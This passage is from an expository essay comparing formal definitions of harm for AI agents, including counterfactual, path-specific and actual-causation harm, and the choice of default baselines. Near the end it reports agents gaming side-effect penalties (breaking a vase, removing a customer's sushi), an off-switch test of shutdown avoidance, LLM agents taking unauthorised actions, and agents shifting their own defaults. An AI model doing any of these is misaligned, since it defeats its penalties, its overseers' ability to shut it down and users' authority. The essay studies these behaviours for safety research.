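It does work for treatment 2 if we add one variable to the model for whether the allergy kills the patient and another for whether the disease does. When a patient dies of the allergy, the disease does not kill her. If we block the route from the treatment to the disease, the disease still does not kill her in the counterfactual without the drug, so she lives. All twenty deaths now count as harm, whether or not the patient was robust, and the expected harm rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

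But treatment 2 benefits patients by stopping the disease, and we have just blocked that route, so the benefit along the remaining route is zero. Benefit minus harm is −0.2, although the drug raises survival by 0.3. The harm-benefit theorem therefore no longer gives the drug's full effect, and an agent that uses this measure as a penalty still has to take the benefits from the ordinary utility. If it does, it acts like an agent that penalises every death from the allergy. In the earlier variant where treatment 2 saves 90% of patients, the agent switches to treatment 1 once λ passes 1, whereas under ordinary counterfactual harm it switches once λ passes 2.

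### A small theft and a painless death

Richens and colleagues test the method on two stories with the same causal structure. In the first, Bob has $2 and Eve is about to steal all of it. Alice, who is also a thief, sees her and steals $1 first, so Eve can no longer rob him. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve and has no clear shot at her, but she can kill Bob painlessly by shooting him.

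| | Theft | Shooting | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither woman acts | Bob keeps $2 | Bob survives | 2 |
| Alice acts | Bob keeps $1 | Bob dies painlessly | 1 |
| Only Eve acts | Bob has nothing | Bob dies under torture | 0 |

If Alice does nothing, Eve acts and Bob's utility is 0. Alice's action gives him 1, so the total harm, counting every route, is zero in both stories. If we block the route from Alice's action to Eve's, Eve does nothing in the counterfactual calculation and Bob's utility is 2. The direct harm is then 2 − 1 = 1 in both stories.

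Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, but Carlson, Johansson and Risberg say in earlier work that the shooter intuitively did not. The two stories have identical equations and utilities, so no calculation that uses the same routes for both can match both judgements. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting.

They defend this by arguing that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, because a speaker may mean either direct harm or overall harm. Shooting someone is directly harmful, but this shooting was not harmful overall. They argue that overall harm is the morally relevant kind in this case, because Alice fired precisely to prevent what Eve would have done. They also cite psychological research showing that people more readily attribute harm to someone who causes it directly than to someone who causes it as a side effect.

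Their earlier comparison with treatment effects applies here too. Suppose that a badly designed trial gives extra care to patients who don't receive treatment 1, and that this care raises their survival rate from 50% to 60%. The treated group's 80% survival rate is then only 20 points higher. To measure what the treatment itself does, a researcher would exclude the effect of the extra care and report 30 points. Both figures are correct, and the definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine which to use.

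The researcher can choose between 20 and 30 points according to what she wants to know about the drug, without first deciding whether the drug is good. But in the two stories about Alice, the choice of route depends on a moral judgement about her, so the result of the formula is that same judgement expressed as a number.

Richens and colleagues suggest measuring the harm of an action in itself by leaving out causal routes that run through other agents' actions. A designer might hope to use this rule in place of judgement. It gives the right answer about the theft but counts the shooting as harmful. It also makes the result depend on whether the threat comes from a person. If Bob were trapped in a fire instead of facing Eve, there would be no other agent's action to leave out, so the rule would count shooting him to spare him the flames as harmless.

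Richens and colleagues appeal to Alice's motive in the shooting. If she had taken the dollar to save Bob from losing two, the same reasoning would favour total harm in the theft as well. To use her motive as a guide, the agent would need it as an extra input, because neither the equations nor Bob's utility includes it.

The choice matters less for an agent that cares only about Bob's interests. With total harm, acting scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent takes the dollar or fires the shot. Bob is better off in both cases if those are the only options. If the agent could instead warn him and leave him with his $2, it would do that. With direct harm, acting scores 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 does nothing while Eve robs Bob or tortures him to death.

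A total harm of zero does not deter an agent with goals of its own, such as Alice, who wants the money. Only the direct measure penalises her theft, but it would also penalise her for the mercy killing. Richens and colleagues accept that the user has to choose between the measures case by case. They contrast this with the approach of Beckers and colleagues, who apply a single definition based on actual causation to every case.

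## Harm as actual causation of an outcome below a default

Path-specific harm counts Alice's theft as harmful only after the user chooses which causal route to block. Beckers and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't require this choice. Under their definition, an act counts as a cause if it makes a difference to the outcome for at least one set of true facts that we could hold fixed. The act is harmful if it also leaves the person below a default utility.

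### The two parts of the definition

The causal part adapts a test that Halpern published in 2015, known as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Like Bontly's account, it contrasts both the cause and the effect with an alternative. Let X be the act, x what the agent did and x′ something else she could have done. Let o be the outcome and o′ a different outcome. Then X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

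- AC1: X = x and the outcome o both happened.
- AC2: there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we keep them at their actual values and change x to x′, the outcome is o′.
- AC3: if the cause consists of several events together, no smaller group of them would do on its own.

When the set of variables held fixed is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. In the robbery, we can hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob. If Alice then does not rob him either, he keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft caused his loss.

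The second part brings in utility. An act harms a person if

- H1: the utility of the outcome is below the default utility d, and
- H2: for some alternative, the act rather than that alternative caused this outcome rather than one with a higher utility.

The act strictly harms her if, in addition,

- H3: had the agent taken that alternative, with nothing held fixed, the person would have been at least as well off as she is.

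H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin. H2 holds, because Robin would have preferred to have them. But if the default is that Robin has no clubs, his outcome isn't below the default, so H1 fails and Batman has not harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues use a case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg to explain why an act must do more than cause an outcome below the default to satisfy H2. Barney takes pill A on Monday, which partly cures a painful disease. Pill B on Tuesday would have completed the cure, but he would have taken B only if he had skipped A, and B does nothing alone. Suppose no cure scores 0, a partial cure 1 and a full cure 2, and the default is 2. Pill A caused an outcome below the default. But without pill A his score would have been 0, whether or not we hold pill B fixed, so H2 fails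 and pill A did not harm him. Skipping pill B did harm him, because taking it would have raised his score from 1 to 2.

### The heart attack and the cannonball

The main reason for using actual causation is preemption. In an example from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive.

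Let H be 1 if Batman has a heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits him. Let S be 1 if the heart attack kills him, K be 1 if the cannonball kills him and D be 1 if he dies. The equations are

S = H

K = C(1 − S)

D = 1 − (1 − S)(1 − K)

The test then runs as follows.

1. In the actual case, H = 1 and C = 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1.
2. If we set H to 0 and hold nothing fixed, S becomes 0, K becomes 1 and Batman still dies. The heart attack fails the but-for test.
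3. If we set H to 0 and hold K at its actual value of 0, then S = 0 and D = 0. Batman lives, so AC2 holds.

If the default is that Batman is alive, the heart attack harmed him. The harm is also strict, because he would have died even without the heart attack. The cannonball did not harm him, because he would have died without it whichever true facts we held fixed.

The verdict depends on including K in the model. If the model contained only H, C and D, we could hold fixed just the fact that the cannonball hits Batman, and he would then die with or without the heart attack. So the model must represent what killed him as well as the fact that he died. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such modelling choices, but argue that people can't properly debate whether there was harm until they make the causal structure explicit.

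They think a machine could face the same problem. A military drone cannot tell a refugee camp from the nearby camp of a rebel group that is about to kill all the refugees. It bombs one of the camps to save the refugees, but hits theirs. The rebels would have killed them anyway, so the counterfactual harm is zero. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them.

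### Two lethal doses

The test treats overdetermination differently. If we remove Carol's dose from Tom's drink, Dan's still kills him. The only relevant fact we can hold fixed is that Dan poisoned the drink, and Tom still dies if we do. So neither Carol's dose nor Dan's is by itself a cause of Tom's death.

If we remove both doses, Tom lives. The two doses together satisfy AC2, and they satisfy AC3 because neither dose satisfies AC2 alone. The pair is therefore a cause, and each dose is what Beckers and colleagues call "part of a cause". But H2 requires a full cause, so by the definition the pair of doses harmed Tom and neither poisoner did.

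Parfit and Feit reached the same verdict by adding a rule about groups, and it likewise gives neither poisoner a reason to refrain. A looser test that let us imagine Dan had not poisoned the drink would count each dose as a cause. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their analysis would work with other definitions of actual causation, so a designer could use such a test but would then have to recheck the other cases.

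The definition avoids two of the problems with plural harm. In Late Shooter, where the second man fires into a corpse, we can hold fixed that the second bullet did not kill the victim. The first shot alone then passes the test, so AC3 rules out the pair of shots as a cause, and the second man harmed nobody. The definition also avoids the contradiction in the case of the two painkillers. In the expanded *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues define a benefit as an outcome above a default that is at least as high as the default for harm. No outcome can be both below the default for harm and above the default for benefit, so the pills cannot both harm and benefit the man who takes them.

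### The car and the safety fence

The driverless car that steers into a fence shows what H3 adds. Let P be 1 if there is a stationary car ahead and F be 1 if the driverless car steers towards the fence. Let FH be 1 if it hits the fence and CH be 1 if it hits the stationary car. Then

F = P

FH = F

CH = P(1 − FH)

Bob, the driver, has a utility of 1 if the car hits nothing, 0.5 if it hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The default is 1.

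In the actual case, the car hits the fence and Bob's utility is 0.5. If the system had done nothing, the car would have hit the stationary car and Bob's utility would have been 0. But we can hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car. If the system then does nothing, the car hits nothing and Bob's utility is 1. Steering rather than doing nothing therefore caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1, so the car harmed Bob.

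H3 fails because doing nothing would have left Bob worse off. The harm is therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that the car was justified in causing it.

We can represent Bob's complaint that the car should have alerted him by adding that option as a third value, F = 2. If Bob is right about his driving, his utility under F = 2 is 1. Steering rather than alerting him then caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1, and alerting him would have been better, so H3 now holds and the car strictly harmed him.

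The definition reduces the dispute to whether the system could have alerted Bob and whether he would have avoided a crash. An investigator could try to answer both questions, but Beckers and colleagues do not claim to settle who is right. The manufacturer partly controls the answer to the first, since it could keep its car's harm from being strict by giving the car fewer options.

### How much harm

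The amount of harm is the shortfall of the actual utility from the default or from the contrast outcome, whichever is lower:

harm = max{0, min{d, U(o′)} − U(o)}

If the act caused the outcome in contrast to several others, the harm is the largest of the values calculated for those contrasts. If the act did not cause the outcome in contrast to any other, the harm is zero.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the formula with a restaurant bill of $100. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and a customary tip of 20% sets the default at 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash. If she leaves all of it, she does not harm the waiter, because she could not have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30 and leaves $5, the harm is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, since the default is now the lower of the two limits. Any tip from $20 to $30 causes no harm, although a tip of $30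 maximises the waiter's utility.

The formula does not depend on how the person would actually have fared without the event. If Batman's life is worth 1 and his death 0, the heart attack has a harm of 1, although it shortened his life by only a millisecond.

The same feature causes trouble when an agent uses the formula to choose between actions. If the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing, steering has a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing gives Bob a utility of 0, and the best contrast is steering into the fence, so the harm is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A car that minimised harm would therefore be indifferent between injuring Bob slightly and injuring him severely. If hitting the fence were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, steering would have a harm of 0.6 and doing nothing a harm of 0.4, so the car would drive straight into the obstacle.

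H3 prevents this. Beckers and colleagues mention a strict version of quantitative harm, which is zero whenever H3 fails. By that measure, steering does no harm and doing nothing still has a harm of 0.4, so the car steers. But they leave H3 out of the rest of *Quantifying Harm* because it rarely makes a difference. H3 matters only when some alternative would actually have been worse, but would have been better with certain facts held fixed. Such cases may be quite common for a machine that has to choose the lesser of two injuries.

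Even where H3 doesn't matter, minimising harm can be a poor rule. In another of their examples, a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores her to 1 but kills her with probability p. If she has got used to her condition, we might set the default at 0.5. The medicine then causes no harm, and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. Beckers and colleagues see this as expressing the idea that we shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. But an agent that minimises harm would refuse the surgery even if p were one in a million, unless it also gave some weight to the benefit.

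### The two treatments again

Beckers and colleagues apply the formula to the two-treatment example by setting the default at being cured. Each death that a treatment causes then has a harm of 1, so we only need to count such deaths. They also compare each option with both of the others, whereas Richens and colleagues compare it only with no treatment.

Treatment 2 caused all 20 deaths that follow it because, as in the path-specific calculation, we can hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill the patient.

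Twenty patients die of the disease after treatment 1. Sixteen of them (80%) are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have lived if they had taken it, so taking treatment 1 rather than treatment 2 caused their deaths. The other four would have died under any of the options, and Beckers and colleagues find no fact that we could hold fixed so that they would have survived under a different option.

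The paper does not give a figure for withholding treatment, but its assumptions imply one. Out of 100 untreated patients, 50 die. Treatment 1 would have failed 40% of those 50 and treatment 2 would have failed 20%, so both would have failed 8%. At least one treatment would have saved the other 92%, so withholding treatment caused 50 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 46 deaths.

| | Deaths per 100 | Counterfactual harm, compared with no treatment | Harm by actual causation, default of being cured |
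|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Both definitions favour treatment 1, but for different reasons. Under counterfactual harm, treatment 2 is worse because it kills ten patients in 100 who would have recovered without any drug. Under actual causation, the whole difference comes from the four patients in 100 who are frail, resistant to treatment 1 and allergic to treatment 2. No option could save these patients, but under treatment 1 they die of the disease, while treatment 2 kills them before the disease does. Each treatment also has 16 deaths that another option would have prevented, so these count equally against both. Doctors who prefer treatment 1 are unlikely to be thinking of those four patients.

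The two measures also lead to different decisions when treatment 2 saves more lives on average. In the variant where only 10% of patients are allergic, treatment 2 causes ten deaths per 100 patients and treatment 1 causes 20 × 0.9 = 18. An agent that minimises harm by actual causation therefore chooses treatment 2, while an agent that penalises counterfactual harm switches to treatment 1 once λ exceeds 2. When the default is being cured, nearly every preventable death counts as a harm, so ranking treatments by harm is close to ranking them by survival.

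### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues argue that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer has a duty to rescue him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

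Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, and let S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire. Then

S₁ = R

S₂ = 1 − R

and the soldier lives only if R = 1 and neither sharpshooter fires. In fact, R = 0, S₁ = 0 and S₂ = 1. Now hold S₁ at 0 and set R to 1. The second sharpshooter doesn't fire, the first is not allowed to, and the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore caused the death. The default must be above the utility of being dead, or the sharpshooter who killed the soldier would not have harmed him either. It follows that the officer harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. H3 doesn't help, since a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off than he was.

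Counterfactual harm is zero here, and so is the direct version, which holds both sharpshooters' behaviour fixed. Richens and colleagues admit that a path-specific measure that blocks only the officer's effect on the first sharpshooter would give the same result as actual causation, but they say this isn't the harm we have in mind.

In their 2024 version, Beckers and colleagues reply with a simpler case. An officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier will obey, and the other is a spy who will do the opposite, so one of them will shoot either way. It seems right to say that the officer caused the death if he gives the order, but much less plausible if he doesn't, although the causal structure is the same. Causation researchers already know of such pairs of cases, and a common response is to add norms to the causal test, such as the difference between ordering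 a killing and not ordering one. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't specific to harm, and set it aside.

They are right about where the problem comes from, but an agent that uses the test would still get the wrong answer. The problem also affects their own figures for the two treatments. On treatment 1, the four patients whom nothing could have saved die of the disease without an allergic reaction. If the model has separate variables for the reaction and the disease, as it does for the heart attack and the cannonball, AC2 lets us hold the absence of a reaction fixed while we switch one of these patients to treatment 2. If the drug still acts on the disease in allergic patients, she is cured. Treatment 1 therefore caused her death, just as the officer caused the soldier's. The total for treatment 1 rises from 16 to 20, and the two treatments tie.

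To keep the figure at 16, we have to either assume that treatment 2 does nothing against the disease in allergic patients or leave the reaction out of the model. The preference for treatment 1 depends on details of the model that Beckers and colleagues say they don't need to give. No trial could establish those details, because every allergic patient who takes treatment 2 dies.

One of the paper's examples also suggests that the test is too permissive. A parent must choose which of two children will live. Suppose she chooses the first. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and switch her choice to the second, both live. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the choice strictly harms the parent, as would choosing the second child. Yet they defend H2 by saying that it would be counterintuitive to count someone as harmed when her outcome is the best possible.

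### Other objections to using a default utility

Three more of Richens and colleagues' objections concern the default and the comparison with every alternative. In the first, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, which she has no obligation to do. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob Bob, or that Eve wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default must be above his utility after the robbery. But Bob would also have been better off if Alice had given him the clubs, so under H1, with the same default, she harmed him too. Lowering the default enough to excuse Alice would also excuse Eve. A separate default for each person's act would solve this, but Beckers and colleagues set one default for the whole situation.

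The second objection concerns harms that someone else compensates for. Bob has $1. Alice steals K dollars from him by hacking into his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him K dollars. He ends up with $1, so if that is the default, H1 fails and Alice does not count as harming him. To measure a harm of K, we would have to set the default at 1 + K dollars or more, so Bob would be entitled to expect more whenever Alice stole more. We could avoid this by measuring Bob's utility before Eve's gift, but then the modeller must also choose when to measure it.

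The third is that treatment 1 should not count as harmful, because doctors usually describe the harms of a medicine by comparison with a control group. The figure of 16 comes from comparing each patient's outcome with her outcome under the best option for her. Richens and colleagues think this comparison may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which option is best for each patient, but nobody in the example can foresee the allergy.

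They also claim that strict harm is essentially their own measure, counterfactual harm, maximized over all possible default actions and with a cut-off at the default utility. This is true when the but-for test alone determines whether an act is a cause. But in the drowning soldier case, there is strict harm even though counterfactual harm is zero for every default action.

### Objections to counterfactual harm

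Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They say this makes withholding treatment preferable to treatment 2, which conflicts with medical practice. This follows for an agent that only minimises harm, but an agent that maximises harm-penalised utility withholds treatment 2 only if λ is above 3, when the treatment's score of 0.8 − 0.1λ falls below the 0.5 for no treatment. Zero harm, in the first row of the table, is still a strange result for a hospital whose job is to treat people.

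Their other main objection is about doctors who follow clinical guidelines. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her original condition. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed her. But if the default action is to follow those guidelines, which Richens and colleagues mention as a possibility, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero.

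Richens and colleagues answer that the default need not be what the doctor ought to do. To find out what the drug did, we should compare it with no treatment, even if the guidelines recommend the drug. They add that Beckers and colleagues make a stronger assumption, because under H1 an act that leaves a person at her default utility cannot harm her, whatever we compare it with.

This answer works, but it means that the user chooses the default to suit the question. Beckers and colleagues similarly complain that causal paths give the modeller too much freedom to tailor the results. Their own definition removes that freedom but still leaves the modeller to choose the default utility, the range of options and which variables can be held fixed. In the two-treatment example, the choice of which variables can be held fixed is enough to remove the difference between the drugs.

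### How hard harm is to compute

Searching for facts to hold fixed takes time. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act caused harm is DP-complete. Roughly, this means it is as hard as any problem that asks whether one puzzle has a solution and another has none, where proposed solutions are easy to check. Here, the first puzzle is to find an alternative and a set of facts that together make the person better off. The second, which must have no solution, is to find a smaller part of the cause that would be enough. If the cause is a single act, only the first puzzle remains.

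Computing the amount of harm is FP^NP[log n]-complete. A program could find the amount quickly if it were given the answers to a few hard yes-or-no questions. It would list the possible amounts in order, check whether the harm is at least the middle amount, discard half the list and repeat. For a thousand possible amounts, this takes about ten questions. The amount is not much harder to find than the answer to one of these questions, but no known method answers them quickly in every case.

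With 20 variables that we could hold fixed, there are about a million sets to try, and with 50 there are more than a thousand trillion. To find an expected harm, the program has to repeat the search for each combination of background factors. The two-treatment example has too few variables for this to be a problem. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical cases to be similar, since a policy-maker can often describe a decision with a few variables or treat many people alike. They also point out that the but-for test, which doesn't require a search for facts to hold fixed, is often enough.

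Richens and colleagues reply that machine learning is useful mainly where nobody can list all the options and outcomes. Their aripiprazole model, for example, has a continuous range of doses. The example gives their objection limited support, because the model has no variables between dose and outcome to hold fixed, and a program could compare every whole milligram from 0 to 30. Long sequences of actions are a bigger problem for the definition. An agent that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions has over a billion possible courses of action, and the definition compares the one it took with all the others. Switching to the but-for test would not reduce the number of comparisons, whereas counterfactual harm requires comparison with only one default policy.

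## Choosing the default

Both teams let whoever applies the definition choose the default. Richens and colleagues compare the outcome with what a default action would have produced, and Beckers and colleagues compare it with a default level of utility. The two methods can give different amounts of harm for the same facts. Suppose Maria has a utility of 0.9 and an operation lowers it to 0.8. Paul has a utility of 0.3 and an operation raises it to 0.5, although a different operation would have raised it to 0.7. If the default action is not to operate, the surgeon harms Maria by 0.1 and does not harm Paul. If the default utility is 0.7, the surgeon does not harm Maria, because her utility is still above 0.7, but harms Paul by 0.2.

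With a default action, someone has to predict each patient's own baseline. Many patients can share one default utility, but setting it means deciding how well off they ought to be.

### Harming and failing to benefit

If Alice had given Bob her golf clubs, he would have been better off. The comparative account, read literally, implies that she harmed him by keeping them. Richens and colleagues avoid this by treating Alice keeping her clubs as the default, so that she merely failed to benefit him.

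They then change the story so that Alice is a clerk in a golf shop who withholds clubs Bob has already paid for. The default is now that she hands them over, so if having clubs is worth 1 to Bob, she does him a harm of 1. Beckers and colleagues similarly change their case of Batman and Robin. In the new version, Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy of many years, at the start of every season. The default is then plausibly that Robin gets clubs, so if Batman buys none this year, Robin is worse off than in the default.

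In every version, one person wants clubs and has them if and only if another person provides them. The equations and utilities are the same, so only the default determines whether not providing the clubs is a harm or a failure to benefit.

In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at receiving a tip and conclude that a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, leaving nothing does no harm. Custom is a reasonable guide here, but customs can be unfair. If customers in a town never tipped immigrant waiters, a default based on custom would imply that not tipping them does no harm.

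The default also depends on who is acting. Suppose a patient dies untreated, although treatment 1 was available and would have saved 60% of such patients. If guidelines required her doctor to give it, the doctor's default is treatment 1 and the doctor's harm is 0.6. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is not to treat her, so the passer-by's harm is zero. Richens and colleagues add that the passer-by's failure to help may still be morally reprehensible.

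### When following the guideline is the default

If following the guideline is the default, the harm of a recommended drug is zero, as in the case of the patient with the rare allergic reaction. It would be zero for every patient treated this way, however many reacted badly.

If the guideline recommended treatment 2, the 10 deaths per 100 patients that previously counted as harm would no longer count, and a doctor who gave treatment 1 instead would harm 16 patients in 100. An agent with this default would have no record of harm from which to infer that the guideline was wrong.

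Comparing the drug with no treatment, as Richens and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem. Using the guideline as the default instead shows whether the patient lost anything because her doctor departed from it. This is useful for judging the doctor, but not the guideline itself. For example, if the guideline required an allergy check and the doctor skipped it, the harm is positive.

A definition that uses a default utility still counts the reaction as a harm, because it leaves the patient below any reasonable level and she would have been better off without the drug. But the default utility also has to be chosen, and if it were set low enough, the definition would also fail to count the reaction as a harm.

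### The candidates

The two-treatment example shows how much depends on the choice. The table gives the counterfactual harm of each option per 100 patients.

| Default | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Whatever would have been best for each patient | 46 | 16 | 16 |

Giving no treatment is the natural default for measuring a drug's effect, because it matches the control group in a trial. It also fits the ordinary idea that people who leave others alone do not harm them. But under this default, a hospital that turns everyone away counts as harming no one, and a harm-averse agent is biased towards inaction.

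If the default is current practice, a hospital can use its own records to see how patients fare under it. This default also protects people who have planned around existing arrangements, but it treats whatever the hospital does now as harmless. Another possible default is the standard of care, which is what the medical profession thinks the hospital should do. Sawant and Stensrud build it into their definition of counterfactual harm. Doctors can look it up before they act, but it has the problem of the allergic reaction, and it changes as medicine does.

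A default based on what the person is entitled to gives the best account of the clerk and the caddy. But it requires us to settle people's rights before we can judge harm, so we could not explain why Bob has a right to the clubs by pointing to the harm of withholding them.

When a machine replaces a human, an obvious default is what a competent human would have done. Beckers and colleagues describe a program that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do, but misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the program with a doctor, while the hospital says that using the program is the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy count.

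Suppose that, out of 100 tumours, doctors miss ten and the program misses five, including one that both miss. Compared with doctors, the program fails four patients and helps nine, but it fails nobody compared with the hospital's own policy, which is to use the program. The family's default, the doctors, seems better to me for deciding whether the program harmed this patient, because under the hospital's default no program the hospital adopted would count as harmful. But a human default becomes less demanding as machines improve, since a program's mistake counts as harm only where a person would have avoided it.

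The strictest default is the best available option. In an example from Shiffrin that Beckers and colleagues discuss, Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and breaks Betty's arm. Veronica harmed Betty if a gentler rescue was possible and the default is the utility of being rescued unhurt. She did not if the default is the utility of drowning, a choice Beckers and colleagues consider quite defensible. A best-option default counts every shortfall from the best option as a harm, so it gives up the distinction that the golf clubs example was meant to illustrate. It also makes the two treatments in the table equally harmful.

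*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares actions in pairs and uses no fixed default. In the variant where treatment 2 saves 90% of patients, it harms 8 in 100 compared with treatment 1 and 5 in 100 compared with no treatment. Both figures are informative, but an agent that has to put a single penalty on treatment 2 still needs to know which one to use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* takes the default decision as given.

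### Doing nothing in a moving car

"No action" has a clear meaning for a doctor who could leave a patient alone, but a much less clear one for a car at speed. Doing nothing might mean holding the wheel where it is, letting go of the controls, or staying in the lane, and the car would end up in a different place in each case.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it ever does nothing, the car crashes. Coffee would spill in the crash, so an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing gets no penalty for spilling coffee. By the same reasoning, if the default is a crash with a utility of 0 for the passenger, then steering into a fence, with a utility of 0.5, does no harm even if the car could have stayed safely on the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest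 following the road as a better default, but note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

### Baselines for side effects

Their paper belongs to a line of research on side effects that faced the choice of default several years before the definitions of harm. An agent that learns to maximise a reward may break a vase on its way across a room if the reward does not mention vases. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty at each step:

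r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the environment, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They use relative reachability for d, which is the average amount by which other states are harder to reach from s than from s′. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead penalise any increase or decrease in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, a method they call attainable utility preservation.

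The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats the sushi, it can't be restored, so an agent that is penalised for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take it off the belt before it reaches him. Agents with either penalty did this and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour.

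We can avoid penalising the agent for other people's meals by comparing the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the start. This works in the restaurant but fails in another test, where a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the measure penalises the agent for it at every later step. With one common form of the reachability penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. It scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. A form that penalised only irreversible losses avoided this, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible.

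Counterfactual harm would not give the agent this incentive, because it counts only losses to a person, and the vase's owner loses nothing when the vase survives. But the definition requires a utility function that includes the vase, and researchers developed side-effect penalties for cases where the designer has left such things out.

Turner and colleagues dealt with the vase by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But the agent can escape the penalty for delayed effects. If it puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too.

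In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. They calculate a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch on the first step, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the second. Comparing this with being shut down would instead give a penalty of 250, using the discount factor in their experiments. The version of their agent without a model of the environment failed this test. The remedy in both papers is to imagine the agent doing nothing for some time after each option and compare the later results.

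According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline reflects an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting state is a good baseline if people have already arranged things as they want them. Inaction from the start is a good baseline if processes already under way will bring about what people want, and stepwise inaction is better if people keep adjusting to what the agent does.

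Measuring harm against stepwise inaction also removes a reason for an agent to repair damage it has caused. Suppose doctors had an antidote that could stop the allergic reaction a day after treatment 2. On the second day, doing nothing means letting an allergic patient die, so withholding the antidote counts as harmless. If the default is instead never to have treated her, withholding it has an expected harm of 0.5, because half of these patients would have lived untreated. An agent that returns to the baseline behaves badly with the vase, but here it would be repairing its own damage.

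Researchers still use these baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction but penalises only changes for the worse. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) let the designer assign a baseline action to each state, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is least harmful by some known measure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes a baseline for measuring an agent's impact from a baseline for judging its performance. It discusses a performance baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, which is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human.

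*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing the agents, rather than by penalising side effects in training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent took an unauthorised action with side effects, such as contacting the wrong person.

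This is close to a default based on entitlement, and a program can check it from a log without counterfactuals. But it detects breaches of authority, which may cause the user no loss, and it misses losses from actions she authorised. It is also hardest to apply when her request is unclear. The violation rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and averaged 8.4% on the others.

### Who should choose

Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, because many factors can affect which default is good, and they expect reasonable people to disagree. For example, people may disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life, and Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default utility.

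Whoever sets the default may have an interest in what counts as harm. A hospital can make its program harmless by definition by using the program's own policy as the default. If a company uses current practice as the default, removing a safety check counts as harm only once. After that, leaving the check out counts as harmless, and restoring it counts as a benefit. An agent could do the same without its owner's help if its past actions can change the default, as they can with stepwise inaction.

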